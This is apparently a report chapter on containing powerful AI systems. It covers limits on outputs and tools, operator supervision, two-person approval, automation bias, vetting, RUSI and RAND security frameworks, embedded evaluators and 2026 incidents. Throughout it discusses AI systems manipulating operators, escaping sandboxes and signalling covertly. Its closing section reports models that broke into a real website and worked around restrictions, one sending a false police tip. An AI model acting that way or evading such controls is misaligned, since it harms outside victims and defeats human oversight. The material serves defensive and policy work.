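| Heavy | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, a very inaccessible data centre, computation on data that stays encrypted | Safe questions, three-way answers, the sealed room | A few decisions for which one short answer is valuable |

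Heavy limits take away most of what people want from a capable system. A single yes-or-no answer can tell a tester that a program has a flaw, but not where it is or how to repair it. She could find the faulty line by asking questions that each halve the part of the program left to search, which takes ten questions for 1,024 lines. Learning how to rewrite the line this way would take far longer.

Light limits fail against a system that can break the software around it. Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Limiting how many words the screen displays doesn't matter once a system has escaped its sandbox. They therefore recommend several dissimilar layers of containment, with lighter containment setups using a subset of the layers in heavier ones. A laboratory built this way can work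 under medium containment and add the heavy layers for one dangerous question.

### Limits on systems that write code and use tools

A 200-line program with 40 characters per line has 8,000 characters. At one bit per character, it carries about 50 times as much information as 100 three-way answers, and it acts when somebody runs it. A limit of a few hundred bits would prevent the system from writing such programs. The sealed room also rules out agents that must search the web or repair a live service, since their actions affect the outside world before the episode ends.

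Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of permitted answers adapts better, because it can become a list of permitted actions. A tool that restarts one of 16 servers limits an agent's choice to four bits, and people can consider all 16 results before they connect it. They can't consider every result of a command line, because it accepts any text. Permitting only listed actions is less flexible, since engineers have to build a new tool whenever a task needs an action that nobody foresaw.

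Actions that are each permitted can be dangerous in combination, just as permitted answers can, for example when an agent reads a private file and then sends an email. The software can track what the agent has done in a session and block outgoing messages once it has opened anything private. This will also block some legitimate work, such as replying to a customer with details from her own account, so the laboratory may need a tool that can send those details only to the address on file.

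A separate model can review an agent's code and return only pass, fail or undetermined, which prevents it from arguing with the operator. It can still pass code that should fail, so its review can supplement tests but not replace them. Operators can also keep requests for code narrow enough to check. A function that sorts a list is easier to test than a whole application, although passing a test doesn't prove that sorting is all the function does.

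The display rules need the least change. An operator who supervises an agent reads its summaries and requests all day, and plain text does not slow the agent down. Free-form summaries give the agent the most room to influence her. A fixed report could list the files changed, the commands run and the tests that failed. Software outside the agent would fill in those fields from its own records. The agent's explanation can go underneath, so that she sees what happened before she reads it.

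## Rules about staff, supervision and joint approval

Even when a laboratory filters what a system reads and limits what it writes, people still decide whether to act on its answers, and some can switch the filters off. Rules about staff cover how the laboratory selects and supervises these people, how long they work with one system, and which actions need a second person's approval.

Turchin lists several such rules as protection against a system that tries to manipulate its operators:

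- A group, never one person, decides whether to release the system.
- The laboratory protects personal information about operators.
- A supervisor oversees each operator, as air traffic control oversees a pilot.
- Messages and actions take effect after a delay, which leaves time to reconsider them.
- Operators follow procedures written in advance and carry no unauthorised disks in or out.
- Software monitors operators for changes of emotion, drowsiness, suspicious keywords and improper access to data.
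- An attempt by the system to talk its way out shuts it down immediately.

Turchin borrows the idea of using several operators from nuclear power stations and airliners. He says pilots typically make several mistakes an hour, yet accidents happen only about once in a million flights because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the mistakes. The comparison is a little too optimistic for an AI laboratory. A co-pilot has no particular reason to make the same mistake at the same time as the pilot, whereas a manipulative AI system could look for an argument that works on both operators.

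A laboratory's supervisor can watch which commands an operator runs and which permissions she changes without reading the conversation that led to them, much as air traffic controllers follow an aircraft's position and height without hearing what the pilots say to each other. Someone should also read the transcripts, preferably someone who can't approve anything.

Written procedures let an operator check a system's request against something other than the system's own reasons for it. If the procedure requires a scan before installing any component, and the system explains why this one doesn't need it, that explanation is a warning sign. Exploratory testing can't follow a script, so the laboratory could set fixed procedures for installing, sending and releasing things, and let testers ask the system whatever they like.

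Automatic shutdown would be hard to use with current models. Google DeepMind found an 8.8% chance of a manipulative technique even in a Gemini model told not to deceive. If every reply independently carried that chance, a 20-reply conversation would set off the alarm about 84% of the time. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable alarms that seem false.

### Insiders and vetting

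*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". This includes careless employees, spies, thieves and people who act out of conviction. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave classified documents to journalists in 2013 because he thought the public should know about the agency's surveillance. Turchin cites his case as a failure of staff monitoring. An employee at an AI laboratory could leak a model because he thinks everyone should have it, or release one because he thinks it is suffering.

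Vetting happens before an organisation trusts someone, and normally includes checks on identity, criminal record, education and work history. It sometimes also includes a search for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. Martin and Mercer note that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. Most people with these traits will never act this way, so the traits are a poor basis for rejecting an applicant.

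A larger limitation of vetting is that most known insiders turned only after they had joined, so even a perfect check before hiring would have missed them. Spies who joined with a plan may be better at avoiding detection, so the known cases could exaggerate this pattern. The limitation matters even more for operators, because the job itself exposes them to a possible cause of turning, as testing LaMDA did for Blake Lemoine.

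Martin and Mercer therefore also recommend measures that continue after hiring, including monitoring, support for staff and confidential ways for colleagues to report concerns. One of the cheapest is to cancel old permissions. Employees who change jobs often keep the access they had before, so after a few years a tester might be able to read the files of three projects and change the settings on a fourth. Removing this access limits the harm she could do, whatever her motive, and doesn't require anyone to judge her character.

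The evidence on insider risk has been called "flimsy", and practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of it. Threats of punishment are also a weak defence against someone who thinks he is preventing a great wrong, because he may accept dismissal or prison. It is more practical to make sure that he can't act alone.

### The two-person rule

During the Cold War the US armed forces adopted a rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers have to turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. After Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators.

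In an AI laboratory, the *two-person rule* means that two authorised people must separately agree to a sensitive action, such as copying a model's weights, connecting it to the internet or turning off a filter. Each person needs a separate login and device, and must understand what the action does. A colleague who clicks "approve" because the operator is in a hurry provides no protection. Stopping a system should need only one person, since an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than a late one.

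Suppose a system makes a misleading case for a dangerous action, and each of two approvers has a 5% chance of accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. But colleagues often share training, assumptions and a deadline, so their errors tend to coincide. If each has an error probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both go wrong is

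*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both accept a bad request is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1 in 60. Once the first approver has accepted it, the second has about a 34% chance of accepting it too, instead of 5%.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept, if each errs 5% of the time | Both accept, if each errs 2.5% of the time |
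|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 138 | 1 in 327 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 126 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |

These correlations are illustrative, and a laboratory would struggle to measure its own. But in the table, if each person has a 5% error rate and the correlation is 0.3, reducing the correlation to 0.1 helps slightly more than halving each person's error rate, and is probably easier.

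The obvious way to reduce it is to keep the second approver from seeing the text that persuaded the first. She should see the exact command, where it will run and what it will change, as recorded by software that the system can't alter. The operator can answer factual questions but shouldn't forward or paraphrase the system's arguments. However, an approver with less context will refuse some legitimate requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, and these errors are independent, the pair will block almost 10% of them.

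The second person should also be chosen at random from outside the operator's team. Suppose 5 of a laboratory's 100 approvers secretly believe that the system ought to be free. If one of them can pick his partner, he will pick another believer. If software picks at random from the other 99, he has about a 4% chance of getting one. He could raise that to slightly more than 50% by making the same request 17 times, so a refusal should go to a supervisor and block further attempts.

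### When a second person doesn't help

Studies of *automation bias* provide some of the most relevant evidence on joint checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the automated system does not flag.

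In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person reduces these errors. In a simple flight simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no difference to either number, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling participants that they must verify.

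Teaching crews about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes was the only measure that helped. These crews obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The crews were students, not professional pilots. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to work through, much as an approver in a laboratory will usually have other work.

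*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) suggests one reason why pairs can do worse than expected. Participants who shared a monitoring task with a partner, and expected only the team to be assessed, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. Even combined, the two partners' results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams then did better.

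Individual feedback is easy to add to a two-person rule. The software can record each approver's decision separately, and the security team can run drills by occasionally submitting a request that a careful person would refuse. If each approver receives one of these requests a week, someone who wrongly accepts 5% of them would make two or three errors a year. Those numbers are too small to rank individual approvers fairly, but together they show how the team is doing.

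### Experts and wrong advice

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. An AI system could gain an operator's trust in the same way, by being reliable for months before it gives one harmful answer.

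A language model can have a similar effect on people who have studied its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The course didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores. It may have reduced their effect, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

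Some studies have found little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the effect was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's content. But the trial looked for changes in the notes, and doctors who don't copy a chatbot might still miss its errors.

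Two remedies look promising for approvers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT, again with errors planted in half the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, averaged from three models of different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A laboratory could give its approvers a similar rating of each proposed command, as long as the system under test can't influence the models that produce the rating.

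The other remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also cites evidence that explanations can make over-reliance worse, although they help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An approver could therefore record a verdict on the command before hearing the operator's reasons. If she changes her mind after hearing them, the log will show that the reasons made the difference.

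### What security training achieves

Studies of phishing provide the best large-scale evidence on whether training helps employees resist deception. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent more than 19,500 employees a fake phishing email about once a month, using ten different messages. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

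On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% fell for a request to reset an Outlook password and 31.0% for a notice about vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between how recently people had completed the annual security course and how often they failed.

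More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later, while each additional static page a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure. This difference suggests that the interactive exercise itself taught people something, although those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with.

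*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test with 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and again found training ineffective. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training can leave employees overconfident. An operator who thinks her training has made her hard to fool might check messages less.

If operator training worked about as well as the San Diego programme, it might cut an approver's chance of accepting a bad request from 5% to 4.5%. If the correlation between two approvers' errors were 0.3, the chance that both accept a bad request would then fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 67. Operators may learn more than busy hospital staff do, because the subject is central to their job, but a laboratory would be unwise to rely on that.

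Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, suggest a better use of such tests. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns. People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skill. The experience of clicking caused little of it, and training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely eliminated that part.

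A laboratory might do well to practise reporting, and to move staff who repeatedly fail drills into roles without approval powers instead of sending them on another course. That could be unfair if the drills are too easy to fail, so they should be able to see the evidence and try again.

### Delays, session limits and rotation

A delay before a sensitive action gives people time to consult a colleague or look at the original data, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that one study found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while another found they relied on it less. Persuasion is also unlikely to wear off overnight. The persuasive effect of GPT-4o's voice had mostly faded after a week, but few projects could wait that long for every approval.

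The strongest reason for a delay is that it stops the AI system from creating urgency. If software holds every deletion for an hour, the operator gains nothing by hurrying, and a colleague who sees the pending request can object. The operator must not be able to shorten the wait alone. The laboratory can decide in advance which actions, such as shutting down a server, may skip the wait in a real emergency.

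Session limits are meant to reduce operators' tiredness and attachment to the model. Nobody knows the right length for a session, and the four-week ChatGPT trial involved too little daily use to settle it. A laboratory could start with an hour and adjust the limit if drills show that errors rise late in a session. It should count all of an operator's sessions together, since eight one-hour sessions with the same model add up to a full day. Shifts make more sense for overseeing an agent that runs overnight, with a handover note that lists what the agent did and leaves out its arguments.

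Rotation moves people to another system or role every few months. US bank regulators recommend a related measure, in which employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks away each year, because a fraud that needs daily attention often comes to light while the person running it is absent. Similarly, a replacement operator might notice that her predecessor had been granting exceptions to an agent.

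But rotating operators also means losing experience. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people became harder to mislead after they had caught the model arguing for a wrong answer, and a newcomer would have to learn this from scratch. New operators are also less likely to recognise unusual behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to replace one of the two operators at a time and have the newcomer read a record of the system's past errors before starting.

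### Harm to testers

Some testers spend their days trying to get a model to produce its worst output, such as descriptions of torture or child abuse. Much of what we know about the effects of this kind of material comes from social media moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't show how common such harm is. Testing also differs from moderation, because a tester who wrote the prompt knows roughly what is coming but has to keep thinking of ways to make the answer worse.

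In 2019, researchers at Google tested two protections for people who moderate images. Showing the images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact of the work, but blurring them completely made the work hard to do. Neither method helps with text, but software can grade most of the answers so that people read only a sample, and testers can divide the worst subjects among themselves. Testers should also be able to decline a subject without giving a reason, since they may have personal experience of it.

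The evidence for a single compulsory counselling session after an upsetting event is poor. A 2002 Cochrane review of such debriefing, led by Suzanna Rose, found that it did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial it appeared to raise the risk. Voluntary help that continues for as long as the person needs it is a better choice. A tester may not be allowed to describe an unreleased model to her own therapist. The laboratory can solve this by having a therapist sign the same confidentiality agreement and agree not to tell the tester's managers what she says.

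Attachment to a system can also cause distress, especially when the developer changes or retires it. The ChatGPT trial measured emotional dependence but didn't test support for people who had become dependent. Sensible precautions include giving notice before retiring a model, having testers do some of their work with other people, and letting a tester hand over a system she has grown too fond of. If she could lose her job or security clearance by asking for help, she will probably hide the attachment from the laboratory.

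### Surveillance, exclusion and dissent

Turchin's proposal to monitor operators' emotions is the most intrusive rule on his list, and it would probably flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is planning harm, and the software flags 90% of such people but also 2% of everyone else. In a staff of 1,000, it would flag about 20 innocent people, and there would be only about a 4% chance that any flagged person was planning harm. The records would also show who is tired, angry or lonely, which would be useful to a manipulative AI system or a foreign spy.

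Monitoring actions on sensitive equipment is easier to defend. A record of who copied a file or changed a permission concerns the laboratory's property, and it can clear an innocent employee as well as expose a guilty one. Staff should know what the laboratory records, who can read the logs and when the laboratory deletes them. The people who read the logs also need supervision.

Some laboratories may want to exclude people by nationality or belief. There is a serious argument for considering foreign ties. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, and a state can threaten an employee's relatives. Export or secrecy laws sometimes leave an employer no choice. But citizenship is a crude test. Snowden, for example, was an American with a security clearance. The US Justice Department ended its China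 Initiative, a campaign against espionage and trade-secret theft, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

Excluding people by belief could weaken joint approval. If a laboratory hires only people who are sure that AI systems have no feelings, or only people who trust the company's safety plan, its approvers will tend to overlook the same things. Rules about conduct are fairer and more useful than rules about belief. An employee may believe that a model is conscious and say so, but may not copy it to a private server.

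Each of these rules also slows work down. If a second person's approval takes 20 minutes, an operator who needs two approvals a day will wait 40 minutes in total, and one who needs twelve will wait four hours. Babcock and colleagues fear that researchers who find a container too restrictive will eventually break something critical to its security to get around it. Keeping the list of actions that need approval short therefore reduces both the time staff spend waiting and their temptation to bypass the rule.

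The objection about dissent is harder to answer, because secrecy rules that keep a model safe can also hide a company's mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Such a channel should lead to someone outside the project, and employees need a lawful way to go to a regulator if the company ignores them, so that they don't have to choose between staying silent and leaking.

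Operators also need a way to report worries about their own judgment. It is embarrassing for operators to tell a manager that they think the system is starting to convince them, and they are unlikely to do it if the usual response is an investigation. When an operator makes such a report, the laboratory can pause her approval powers for a few days, without a mark on her record or a loss of pay, and have someone else review her recent decisions. It can also find out which argument was persuading her before the system uses it on a colleague.

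## How laboratories and outside evaluators handle access in 2026

The most detailed public rules on access to powerful AI systems protect a developer's secrets from thieves, spies and careless visitors. They offer much less protection to operators whom the system misleads, or to strangers whose websites a test reaches by mistake. Laboratories also have unpublished internal rules, which may cover subjects missing from the public documents.

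### RUSI's framework for outside evaluators

When an outside tester wants to examine an unreleased model, the developer has to decide how much to show her and how to protect it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a shared way to make that decision. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

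Laboratories and outside evaluators distinguish three depths of access. With *black-box* access, the tester sends questions and sees answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or the ability to train it further. *White-box* access includes the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, along with its training data and design documents. Deeper access allows a more accurate assessment but exposes more to theft.

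The framework has seven risk categories:

- *Model theft*: someone obtains a working copy by taking the weights or by training another model on its answers.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation*: someone changes the model itself, for example by training a hidden trigger into it.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets around the model's safeguards without changing the model. This includes prompt injection.
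- *Accidental exposure*: sensitive information gets out through human or technical error.
- *Credential compromise*: an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- *Access persistence*: an account stays active after the evaluation ends, and someone exploits it.

An eighth column of their matrix covers weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, which they treat as a possible result of the others.

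The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Hurel and colleagues mention six types in their summary, but the matrix has eight rows, ranging from asking questions to controlling the computers that run the model. A high rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access, not that the attack is likely.

The row for asking questions and reading answers applies to most testers. The table gives that row's ratings and one of the proposed controls for each risk.

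| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | One proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers | Logging and review of sessions |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Repeated questions map what the model can do | Review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | | |
| Safety bypass | High | Someone finds a weakness in the model's refusals | A time limit on adversarial testing |
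| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone spreads a method that works | Vetting of the evaluators |
| Accidental exposure | Low | A tester reveals a weakness by mistake | Security training |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A tester's login leaks | Hardware security keys |
| Access persistence | Medium | A tester keeps querying after the agreed period | Automatic expiry of logins |

The only high rating is for safety bypass, which the developer has often asked the tester to look for. The developer can't remove that risk without cancelling the test, so the controls limit how long the tester can look and what she does with her findings. Permission to change the model's internals has four high ratings. Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type of access, so a tester who only needs answers shouldn't have it.

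Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some need rechecking. The matrix marks credential compromise as not applicable to tools and test environments. But this type of access includes authentication tokens, which work like passwords, and another table in the paper lists credential compromise among the risks of this access. A laboratory could use the matrix as a checklist, but it should review the empty cells too.

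The framework's scope matters more to an operator's safety than any single rating. It covers only harm that people cause or make possible, and deliberately excludes cases where the model misbehaves on its own. The row for questions and answers therefore does not cover what the answers might do to the person reading them. A tester could use a hardware key, stay within her agreed period and report every weakness to the developer, and the model could still persuade her to run a harmful command. The session log, though kept to catch theft, would at least let investigators look for signs of persuasion afterwards.

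### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

A laboratory has to decide who may use a model and which attackers its security should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

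In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the fifth security level into requirements. They imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state support. Their preliminary draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special chips, so that laboratories can reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of this level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to follow it.

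Under the draft, every job has one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how much access it gives to the models that need the most protection and to critical equipment. Each level adds obligations:

| Sensitivity level | Obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Notice of travel, agreement to joint authorisation |
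| 5 | Special procedures for people who look after the weights, restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the employer also interviews the person and their references. The employer repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Repeating them is useful because most known insiders turned against their employer after they were hired.

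Work on protected models takes place in "Red Zones", which are shielded against radio leaks and insulated against eavesdropping. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Visitors pass through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people at level 5 may enter without an escort. Two people, at least one of them from level 5, must approve operations on the weights.

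These rules would be awkward for an outside evaluator. Without level 5 clearance, she would have a cleared escort throughout the visit. The escort would probably be an employee of the company she was assessing, and staff might hesitate to tell her about a problem in front of a colleague. With clearance, she could work without an escort, but the company would decide whether she passed its checks, and she would accept restrictions that continue after the job ends.

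The draft also sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled on a figure. At a hypothetical one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to get out, even if every other defence had failed. Like Lampson's cap on the bill, the limit works because the thief needs a large amount of data. It doesn't protect against persuasion, because one megabit per second is enough for about forty 500-word answers every second.

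Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but this version of the draft has no measures specifically for it. Some of the measures against spies would still help. The draft requires shielded cabinets for the computers that run the most sensitive models, partly because an advanced model might vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send a covert message. Yampolskiy raised the same worry earlier, using the example of a cooling fan that signals in Morse code.

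The hardest open question in the draft is whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a hostile state's agents. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help, possibly through classified contracts or new laws. They also ask how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether California and Illinois laws allow the monitoring they propose. California's laws are especially important because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

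*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the US government's AI Security Center could give companies intelligence about insider threats, and that companies should employ security officers who understand clearances. Government help would make it harder for a foreign service to place someone in a laboratory. It could also give officials a say in who may evaluate a company, and might shut out foreign experts the company would have trusted.

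### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, an outside evaluator might need the developer's permission to publish anything. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning.

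In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR depends on Anthropic's continued agreement for its access.

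Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. The redactions must fall into narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It has said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

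OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access in September. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
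- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will assess the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The published terms allow a comparison of three of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Redactions in narrow categories |
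| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential information; conditions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

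NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord, in which companies made a looser promise to work with independent evaluators.

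The difference in redaction terms could matter more than the difference in access. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI object to nearly any evidence. Apollo Research has a partial safeguard in that OpenAI can't ask it to remove something simply because the finding is unfavourable. Both organisations may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a record of which access requests OpenAI approved or refused, and its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

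The rule about internal models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. In its case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research pointed out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish any results about one. If it found a serious problem in such a model, it would report it to the board committee but not to the public.

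Evaluators take on security duties in return for access. OpenAI approves each of Transluce's embedded staff after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest, and it provides the devices they use on site. Company equipment makes it harder for an evaluator to lose or leak secrets, but it may also let the company see who contacted her and what she wrote. An employee with a serious concern might therefore prefer to speak to her in person.

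She may still find it hard to use what that employee tells her. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's claim. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also weakens the testimony of the people who know most.

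Developers also want time to fix what evaluators find. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this is one of the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September. Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that outsiders could exploit as soon as they read about it, but much less sense for a finding that the company's managers ignored a warning.

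Access has little value if the evaluators lack skill or the company ignores them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, which would at least make it obvious when a company went ahead even though evaluators had refuted a claim.

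### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In April, news reports described unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. RUSI's framework fits this kind of case well, since its controls include scoped permissions, hardware keys, monitoring for unusual activity and automatic expiry. A hardware key only shows that its holder has logged in, so if a contractor shares or misuses genuine access, the developer needs to detect it from the pattern of use.

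Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models, ran a test that went wrong in a way the framework barely covers. OpenAI says its models were supposed to break into a simulated target and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site, then found and used login details for it.

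The model apparently treated the real site as part of the exercise, and the victim had no connection to the test. Nobody had stolen the model or bypassed its safeguards. Two simple precautions would have made this much less likely. Evaluators can give fictional targets names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use them. They can also check for internet access from inside the test environment before they start the model, because the environment may be connected even if the model has been told it is offline.

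In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that the police objected that the incident took two months to detect and report. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

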